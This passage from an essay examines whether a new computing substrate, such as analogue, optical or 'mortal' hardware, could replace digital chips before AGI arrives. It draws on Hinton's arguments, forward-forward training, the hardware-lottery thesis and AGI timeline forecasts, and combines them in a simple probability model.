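Suppose a layer has three units and a threshold of 3. On the correctly labelled image they output 1, 2 and 0, so the goodness is 5 and P is 88%. On the wrongly labelled one they output 1, 1.5 and 0, so the goodness is 3.25 and P is 56%, which is too high. To lower it, the layer reduces each weight in proportion to the weight's input multiplied by its unit's output. The circuit can measure both numbers at the weight. This rule assumes that a larger weight passes on more signal, but it doesn't require knowing exactly how much, or anything about the later layers.

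*Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023) describes a network that classifies a new image by trying every possible label and picking the one with the highest total goodness across its layers. For ten digits, this takes ten passes. Training needs less memory than backpropagation because the network doesn't have to store every layer's outputs for a backward pass.

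The method works on easy images and much less well on hard ones. A reproduction in *Mono-Forward* (2025) correctly classified 97.76% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, 88.56% of the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST and 53.90% of the images in CIFAR-10. It used a simple fully connected network, a type that does badly on CIFAR-10 with any training method. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the plain method never settled on a solution. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) reports only about 92% for MNIST and 81% for Fashion-MNIST, so the results depend a lot on the set-up.

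Later variants do better but still fall behind backpropagation on large tasks. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) reports that a variant called HFF, used to train the standard VGG16 design from scratch, scored 25.70% on ImageNet, a test with photographs in 1,000 categories. The same design scores above 70% when trained with backpropagation. None of these results is for a language model.

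Other methods besides forward-forward can train hardware without a model of it. Ulmann and colleagues describe one for resistor networks. The circuit settles twice, the second time with its output pulled slightly towards the right answer, and each resistor then changes according to the difference between the squares of the voltages across it in the two settled states. In *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train each layer separately, without a digital model or paired inputs, and report that their method adapts to severe hardware faults. If methods like these scaled to large networks, they would remove one of the main obstacles to mortal hardware.

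### Why Hinton came to favour digital machines

By May 2023 Hinton put more weight on what mortal hardware would give up. In the abstract of his Cambridge lecture *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2023), he wrote that digital computation was "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological computation. His reasons were that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analogue hardware, and that digital copies can pool what they learn.

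Suppose four copies of a network, each with a particular weight set to 0.50, train on different data. The changes computed from their data are +0.04, −0.02, +0.01 and +0.01, which average +0.01, so all four set the weight to 0.51. Each copy has then learned from the other copies' data as well as its own. For a single step of the simplest kind of training, the result is the same as if one copy had trained on all the data. Companies already train large models this way.

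Separate analogue devices can't combine what they have learned by averaging their weights if each has learned its own solution. One network might use its first unit to detect edges and its second to detect colours, while another does the reverse. Averaging their weights would give two units that each respond partly to edges and partly to colours. The devices have to teach each other through their outputs instead, using a method called distillation. A student network sees the same inputs as its teacher and adjusts its weights until its answers match. Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

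### Comparing the bandwidth

Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits, according to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a third-party summary. This is plausible, since Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter. In a podcast excerpt from CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections share "of the order of a trillion bits" at a time.

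The table compares four ways to send one set of changes to a trillion weights, at 16 bits per change, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits in total. It assumes the teacher chooses among 100,000 possible tokens and produces 100 tokens a second.

| Channel | Bits per message | Messages needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight changes, over a 400-gigabit network link | 1.6 × 10^13 | 1 | 40 seconds |
| Teacher's probabilities for all 100,000 tokens | 1.6 million | 10 million tokens | 28 hours |
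| Teacher's probabilities for the 100 likeliest tokens | 3,300 | 4.8 billion tokens | 1.5 years |
| Spoken sentences, one every five seconds | 100 | 160 billion | 25,000 years |

The two middle rows show that Hinton's comparison with human speech overstates the handicap of analogue machines. These machines could exchange lists of probabilities, which carry far more information than sentences do. But a list of 100,000 probabilities contains much less information than its raw size suggests, because nearly all of them are close to zero, so the real figure is probably closer to the third row. The student also has to do the training computation for every token.

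Bits are also a crude measure of knowledge, because weight changes contain a lot of redundancy. In 2017, a method called deep gradient compression shrank the messages that carry these changes by a factor of 270 to 600 without losing accuracy on the networks tested. If that compression worked as well on a trillion-weight model, conveying the useful part of one exchange in sentences would take about 40 to 95 years, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

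In an interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton also says that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections but know far more than a person, who has 100 trillion. This suggests to him that chatbots have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. But chatbots are trained on far more text than a person reads, so the comparison supports only his view that digital machines can acquire more knowledge in total.

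OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") presents two objections from a physicist. The first is that digital copies don't do exactly the same thing in practice, because rounding and the order of operations vary between machines. This matters little for sharing, because the copies can return to identical weights after every exchange. The second is that chatbots in use don't learn from their conversations, since developers do most of the training before release. This is a fair correction to Hinton's remark that copies share what they know "instantly", but the copies do share during training, when most of the learning takes place.

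### The case that AGI needs a mortal body

Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, take the opposite side. They argue that "a crucial pathway" to AGI lies in machines whose software is inseparable from their hardware. Their definition of a mortal computer has five conditions:

1. It has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, and an internal model of how the two affect each other.
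2. It has built-in needs, such as avoiding overheating, that make it act to keep itself going.
3. It keeps the quantities it depends on within a safe range, as a body does with temperature.
4. Its perception, its learning and the changes to its own structure all follow Friston's free energy principle, which roughly means that they reduce the gap between what its model predicts and what it senses.
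5. Its designers developed the hardware and software together.

They give three main reasons for building such machines.

Ororbia and Friston want machines to compute where they store their weights, as brains do, to avoid the time and energy spent moving data between memory and processor. But digital chips such as IBM's NorthPole already do this, and their weights can be copied. So a large part of the efficiency gain doesn't require hardware whose skills can't be copied.

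The argument from embodiment is that an organism's body shapes its mind. For example, people partly re-enact seeing and doing when they think about objects. This is a reason to give an AI sensors and limbs, or at least experience of acting in the world. But a digital computer can control a robot and learn from what happens to it, and the learned weights can still be copied.

Living things know, or act as if they know, that they can die, and Ororbia and Friston think this drives adaptive behaviour. But they mean something different by mortality than Hinton does. A crossbar chip trained to recognise digits is mortal in his sense because its weights are useless on other hardware, yet it has no needs and does nothing to survive. A digital robot that looks for a charger when its battery runs low does act to keep itself going, though its software is immortal in Hinton's sense. So even if AGI needs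 something to lose, that doesn't mean it needs weights that can't be copied.

Their examples don't rule out copying either. One is the homeostat, an electromechanical machine that the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s. When a disturbance pushed one of its variables out of range, it tried new switch settings until the variable returned to range. A short program can imitate this. The fifth condition also leaves copying possible, since Google designed its TPUs together with the software for neural networks.

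To show that AGI needs mortal computation, someone would have to name an intellectual task that a machine can't do because its weights can be copied. None of the three reasons identifies one. Ororbia and Friston claim less than their central argument suggests, saying that mortal computation "may be necessary" for AGI and calling it "one possible key". They also say that their definition doesn't commit them to any particular substrate, and that faster paradigms such as quantum computing would still belong to the immortal tradition, so on their view changing the substrate would not be enough by itself.

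Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea of mortal computation. It could be an ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer knows, or one that escapes some of the limits of Turing machines. Only the second reading could support a claim that there is something digital machines cannot do, and it would need the kind of uncomputable physics that Penrose proposed. Kleiner's own argument is about consciousness, not ability.

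### How much copying is possible in practice

Most analogue chips are not fully mortal, because the engineers who load them keep the digital original and can write it to another chip by the same trial and error. *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) describes the trade-off in resistive memory, where accepting a narrower range of values leaves less error but takes more rounds of writing. By the worst-case figures for IBM's phase-change chip, rewriting all 64 crossbars one after another would take about a second, so the main loss is in precision rather than time.

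Reading weights out of a chip that has learned on its own is harder, because there is no original to check them against. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) compares four ways of reading the weights in one kind of analogue silicon chip. Leakage and interference between neighbouring cells affect all four measurements, and a weight "can accurately be written only if it can be accurately read". In *Hinton*, the forum user "the gears to ascension" (2023) suggests combining an imperfect scan of the chip with distillation, so that the copy starts close to the original and learns the rest from the original's outputs. An engineer could also distil the chip into a digital network once and load every later chip from that. Both ideas are plausible but untested.

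Recent experiments show that trained weights can move to analogue hardware with modest losses. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) adapts trained language models without retraining them, mainly by applying mathematical rotations that reduce the effect of device and converter errors. The results for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, come very close to those of a specially retrained version. The results for a Llama model with about a billion weights come within 2.7 percentage points of its retrained version. The rotations require some extra digital arithmetic.

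Xi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters*, ran the same trained network on light, radio-frequency electronics and sound waves without adjusting it. It sorted pictures of T-shirts, trousers, sneakers and bags with 97.6%, 98.4% and 98.2% accuracy, respectively. The device stores no weights. A signal generator sends in the image and the network's 12,348 weights together, as the strengths of different frequencies, and the physics of the device multiplies them. The weights therefore stay in digital memory, where they are easy to copy, but the design loses the main advantage of in-memory computing. Device quirks can still reduce accuracy. In the team's calculations, driving the optical modulator too hard in the first layer cut it from 98.4% to 55.4%.

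When a software model doesn't match a device well, including the device in training helps. *Lithography-free in situ photonic inverse design* (2026) describes an optical chip that had to send four inputs to four outputs in a shuffled order. Training ran each forward pass on the real chip and used a digital model only to calculate the corrections. About 1% of the light leaked into the wrong outputs, compared with about 3% after training entirely in software.

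Tuning the settings to fit one chip's flaws improves the result but makes it less portable. An operator with 10,000 such chips would have to tune each one separately, while a digital operator would train once and copy a file 10,000 times. How much of a skill is lost in moving it to another chip therefore depends mostly on where it was learned.

| Where the skill was learned | How to move it | What the move loses |
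|---|---|---|
| Digital machine, run on digital chips | Copy the weights | Nothing, on the same type of machine |
| Digital machine, run on analogue chips | Write the original weights to each chip | A few points of accuracy in recent tests |
| Digital machine, then tuned on one analogue chip | Write the original weights and tune again | The tuning, which each new chip has to repeat |
| One analogue chip from the start | Read out the weights and retrain, or distil | Unknown for large networks |
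| Living neurons | Train another culture | Nearly everything, since nobody can read or set the individual synapses |

For AGI, the approaches in the second and third rows keep most of what Hinton values in digital machines, because copies can still pool their learning during digital training. Moving training to analogue hardware would require either closely matched devices or a much faster way to transfer what they learn between them.

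## Could a new substrate be ready before AGI arrives?

A new substrate needs more than a way to train networks and move their weights. Fischer and colleagues say digital CMOS dominates AI mainly because factories can make it in bulk, people can program it and mature tools surround it, and not because other materials are incapable. To train a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable of its time), a replacement would need:

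- Volume manufacturing. Matching the 16-bit speed of 100,000 B200s would take about 3.5 million of Lightmatter's optical processors.
- Memory that can hold trillions of weights and accept changes to them at every training step.
- Networking fast enough for the chips to exchange those changes before the next step begins.
- Software that translates a researcher's description of a network into instructions for the device, as PyTorch does for GPUs.
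- Algorithms that learn well on the device at large scale.

By 2012, GPUs already had nearly everything needed to train neural networks. Gamers bought them by the million, CUDA was five years old, backpropagation was much older, and two cards in one PC could work together without special networking hardware. No new substrate has more than one or two of these advantages today.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) applies to computing the "Anna Karenina principle", which says that success needs many things to go right and one missing factor is enough for failure. If each of the five requirements had a 70% chance of being ready within ten years, and the chances were independent, the probability of all five being ready would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a company that solved the manufacturing problem would attract money for the software too.

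### From the laboratory to the factory

The chip industry's own new technologies have taken between six and 33 years to reach volume production.

| Technology | Early laboratory result or start of work | Volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1986, NTT | 2019, TSMC | 33 |
| FinFET transistors | 1989, Hitachi | 2011, Intel | 22 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2008, AMD and Hynix | 2015, in an AMD graphics card | 7 |
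| Stacked flash memory | 2007, Toshiba | 2013, Samsung | 6 |

In a FinFET, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate wraps around three sides, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. Researchers at Berkeley made much shorter versions in the late 1990s. Counting from their work instead of Hitachi's cuts the delay to about 12 years.

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints circuits with light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines used. Air and glass absorb this light, so engineers had to run the process in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. They also struggled for years to make the light bright enough. They settled on firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

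The two memory technologies were quicker because they mostly rearranged devices that factories already knew how to make. New designs on an existing production line are quicker still. Google designed its first TPU and put it into its data centres in about 15 months. According to Hooker, a new chip typically takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, while hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years.

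Some candidates could therefore be ready much sooner than others. Extropic's thermodynamic chips use standard CMOS transistors, so an ordinary chip factory can make them once the design works. A new material can take decades. In 1968, Stanford Ovshinsky described electrical switching in the kind of material that phase-change memory uses, and companies began selling the memory in quantity about 40 years later. A new material can also fail after reaching production. Intel began selling Optane, which most analysts identified as phase-change memory, in 2017 and abandoned it in 2022.

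Optical processors are probably in between, since factories can already print light channels on silicon. In 2017 a group at MIT used an optical chip to recognise spoken vowels. Adding the table's range of six to 33 years gives volume production between 2023 and 2050, though 2023 has already passed without it.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. By her account, researchers developed backpropagation and the main type of image-recognition network between 1963 and 1989, but most of the field took three decades to accept deep networks as promising. She attributes the delay to the poor performance of CPUs on matrix arithmetic, which GPUs happened to handle well.

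To show the difference, she cites a 2012 Google experiment in which 16,000 CPU cores trained a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with a few GPUs. Hooker says they used two CPU cores and four GPUs, although their abstract lists three GPU machines. By either count, they used far less hardware than Google.

The same thing can now happen to ideas that don't suit GPUs. Capsule networks, a design from 2017, were meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. According to Hooker, they ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. A chip pays for itself only if people use it for more than about three years, so chip designers build for the networks that companies already use.

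*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that concentrating on methods that run well on today's hardware speeds progress but could lock researchers into transformers. They might then neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which starts from noise and refines a whole passage at once. The lock-in isn't complete, since Google showed an experimental text-diffusion model in May 2025.

Hooker admits that her thesis is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Neural networks also lacked large collections of labelled data before about 2009, so hardware was not the only obstacle. But the thesis still matters here if hardware explains only part of the delay in their success. If several routes to AGI exist, researchers will probably finish the GPU-based one first, even if another would have been more efficient.

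### Earlier machines built for AI

People have built special machines for AI since the 1950s, and some of them used a new substrate. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron detected shapes with 400 light sensors and stored its weights in adjustable resistors, which electric motors turned as it learned. But the perceptron had already run in 1958 as a program on an ordinary IBM 704, where it learned to tell marked cards apart. The Mark I was faster at its one task, but the IBM 704 could also run other programs.

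Lisp machines were digital computers built to run Lisp, which was the main programming language of AI research. They were developed at MIT in the 1970s, and companies such as Symbolics sold them in the 1980s for about $70,000 or more. Lisp has to check constantly what type of data it is handling, and the machines did this in hardware while they did the arithmetic. From about 1987, cheaper workstations from companies such as Sun ran Lisp fast enough for most users, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

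Another digital machine, the Connection Machine of the mid-1980s, had up to 65,536 very simple processors working in parallel. Hooker says it suited logic programming better than neural networks, though researchers ran backpropagation on one in 1987. Its maker went bankrupt after the US defence research agency DARPA stopped paying for it.

Intel's ETANN chip, introduced in 1989, was the closest predecessor of today's analogue in-memory chips. It had 64 artificial neurons and stored 10,240 weights as electric charge in the same cells that did the multiplying. It could do about two billion multiplications a second, but its precision was only about six bits, and users normally trained the network on a digital computer before loading it into the chip. Analogue chips still have these problems 37 years later, and ETANN never found a large market. Hooker says a promising analogue neural chip from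 1991 also lacked a consumer market to pay for it, and that custom silicon made each new version too expensive.

These machines lost to ordinary chips that had far more buyers and improved every year. Ordinary chips have improved more slowly since then, but they have more buyers. Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in $115 billion in the year to January 2025. Extropic's letter of intent with the US government is for up to $75 million, or about six hours of that revenue. In 2018 DARPA committed $1.5 billion to new microelectronics research, or about five days of it. Hooker expected the main obstacle to be funding hardware without an immediate commercial use, and listed analogue, optical, neuromorphic, biological and quantum machines among the risky cases.

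### How scarce power changes the incentive

Spending on this scale also rewards anyone who can do the same work with less electricity. The size of the reward depends on whether the customer can get more power. When Nvidia announced the B200, its chief executive put the price at $30,000 to $40,000. Running one at its full 1,000 watts for five years takes 43,800 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $3,500 at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. So a rival chip that did the same work with no electricity would save its owner only about a tenth of the purchase price, which isn't enough to make a company rewrite its software and retrain its models.

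Efficiency is worth more to a company that can't get more power. A 100-megawatt site can run at most 100,000 B200s. A chip with three times the efficiency would let the same site do three times the work, which might be worth billions of dollars if the alternative is to wait years for a new power line. Permits and grid connections therefore matter more to the case for a new substrate than electricity prices do.

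A new substrate has to make the whole system more efficient, not just the multiplication. Scarce power also favors better digital chips, which need no new software, and companies that supply their own generators.

### When forecasters expect AGI

The time available to develop a new substrate depends on when AGI arrives. Forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters define AGI differently.

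About 1,900 people have forecast on the site Metaculus when the first "general AI" system will be devised. In late October 2026, the median answer was 8 November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, lists some of the criteria. A single system has to pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges trying to catch it out can send text, images and audio. Under the full question, the system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car when given a suitable robot body. That physical task makes the question stricter than the definition of AGI used here.

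The Metaculus date moves a lot. An October 2025 copy of the original question, Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), shows a median of June 2033. By July 2026 the median had moved to October 2032, and it then moved almost two years earlier in three months.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 on when AGI will arrive. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"; Lee, 2026) reports that the institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of human experts on 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as people do. The median date was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The typical expert gave that an 80% chance, so the median without the assumption would be later.

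Lee's main target is the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, whose 2026 edition predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Lee asks how anyone will grade the AGI prediction.

The shortest forecast comes from AI Futures, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI as defined here, will arrive before 2028. They also expect an AI researcher better than any human team in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much.

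Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues conclude that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November 2026. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. It is also risky to rely so heavily on one estimate with such a wide range. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of their superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that people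 are overreacting.

The 2050 date looks too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he reports that his own forecasts also underestimated progress. Underestimating benchmarks over 18 months doesn't prove a forecaster wrong about AGI, but it is a reason to trust the later dates less.

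### Estimating which comes first

A simple model can combine these dates with the yearly rate of substrate changes estimated from computing's history. Let s be the chance per year of a change of substrate and a the chance per year of AGI. If both chances stay constant and neither affects the other, then

P(substrate change first) = s / (s + a)

On any given day, the chance of a substrate change is proportional to s and the chance of AGI is proportional to a. When one of them finally happens, s / (s + a) is the chance that it was the substrate. To get a from a forecast, note that with a constant rate the chance of no AGI after T years is e^(−aT). At the median date this equals one half, so

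a = ln 2 / T

The Metaculus median is 3.9 years from early December 2026, which gives a = 0.693 / 3.9, or about 0.18. At the older historical rate of s = 0.05, the chance that the substrate changes first is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.18), or 22%. At the rate since 1970, s = 0.018, the chance is 9%.

| Forecast | Median | a | Substrate first, s = 0.05 | Substrate first, s = 0.018 | s = 0.05, but no change possible for five years |
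|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, midpoint of its range | End of 2027 | 0.65 | 7% | 3% | Under 1% |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | November 2030 | 0.18 | 22% | 9% | 9% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | 0.12 | 30% | 13% | 16% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | 0.029 | 63% | 38% | 54% |

The chance that a new substrate will be ready before AGI depends more on when AGI arrives than on how often substrates change. At the same rate of change, it is 63% under the 2050 forecast and 22% under the Metaculus forecast.

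The assumption of a constant rate is tolerable for AGI. It implies a 25% chance by July 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2034, while Metaculus forecasters give March 2028 and October 2036. The assumption is much worse for a new substrate, because it makes a takeover as likely next year as in 2040, even though factories need years to reach volume production. The last column corrects for this crudely by allowing no change in the first five years, which multiplies the result by e^(−5a), the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then. The fastest example above of a new technology reaching volume production took slightly longer than five years, so the corrected figure is still generous to the new substrate.

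The true rate may be higher than s, since a substrate used only for AI would not have to take over all of computing. But the model counts the substrate as first even if AI developers take many more years to move to it, during which they might build AGI on digital chips.

The two rates are also linked. If digital chips stop improving, AGI will probably come later, and replacements will get funding sooner. Both effects raise the chance that the substrate changes first, so the model probably understates that chance in futures where AI progress stalls.

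The calculation doesn't apply if AGI can't exist without a new substrate, because the substrate would then have to come first or AGI would never arrive. Someone who gave that possibility a 10% chance, and otherwise trusted the 22% figure, would put the overall chance that a new substrate comes first at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22, or about 30%, counting only futures in which AGI arrives. About a third of that total comes from the possibility that a new substrate is necessary, for which the history of past changes provides no evidence.

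### AI that designs the hardware

AI might speed up the search for a new substrate. Hooker mentions experiments that used machine learning to arrange the parts of a chip, and Google has since used the method on its TPUs. But design is only part of the work. If a new chip takes 18 months to design and 12 to manufacture and test, an AI that did the design in two months would cut the total from 30 months to 14, making the project only about twice as fast. Developing a new material takes many rounds of making samples, measuring them and changing the recipe. AI could reduce the number of rounds by predicting results better, but it can't shorten the time needed to heat a sample or process a wafer.

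Today's speed-up is also in software. The 1.7-fold figure is for AI progress at one company, whose researchers can test ideas on chips they already have. If the same factor applied to the search for a new substrate, s would rise from 0.05 to 0.085, and the chance of a change before the Metaculus date from 22% to about 33%. That is a rough upper estimate, because device research depends far more on physical experiments.

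A much larger speed-up would need AI that could do nearly all the work of device physicists and process engineers. Such an AI would already be close to AGI, so most of its effect on hardware would come after AGI arrives. Forecasters on Metaculus expect about 28 months between the first weak form of AGI and superintelligence, with half the probability between 8 and 117 months. Even 117 months is less than the 10 to 20 years a new material typically needs.

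### Whether a new paradigm means a long delay

Many critics of language models think AGI needs a new "paradigm", by which they usually mean a new kind of algorithm. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this need not take long. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will last about t more. Under this rule, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

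x / (t + x)

Transformers are nine years old, so there is a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. An advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. He expects the new idea to spread quickly once someone finds it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but by his account developers spent most of that time building up to larger amounts of computation, which they now have.

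Commenters on another post about new paradigms, Byrnes's *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, are less confident. One points out that a short guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they still took many years of research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy doubts that the arguments for a new paradigm justify more than about a 25% chance of one within ten years, but adds that a new paradigm could build on language models. Alexander's estimate for the algorithm is still a reasonable rough guess, because the number of AI researchers has grown so much.

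It doesn't carry over to a new substrate. The transistor has been the standard device for about 66 years, so the same rule gives a 25% chance of a replacement within 22 years and about 6% before the Metaculus date. His argument about existing computers also works against a new substrate. A laboratory can try a new algorithm on the GPUs it owns within days, but it can use them to test a new device only by simulating it.

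The longest delay would come if AGI needed a new algorithm that ran well only on a new substrate. If researchers waited for the hardware before looking for the algorithm, the two delays would add up. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends developing algorithms for hardware before it is widely available, which also creates demand for that hardware. Extropic, for example, has developed a transformer-like model for its unreleased Z1 chip.
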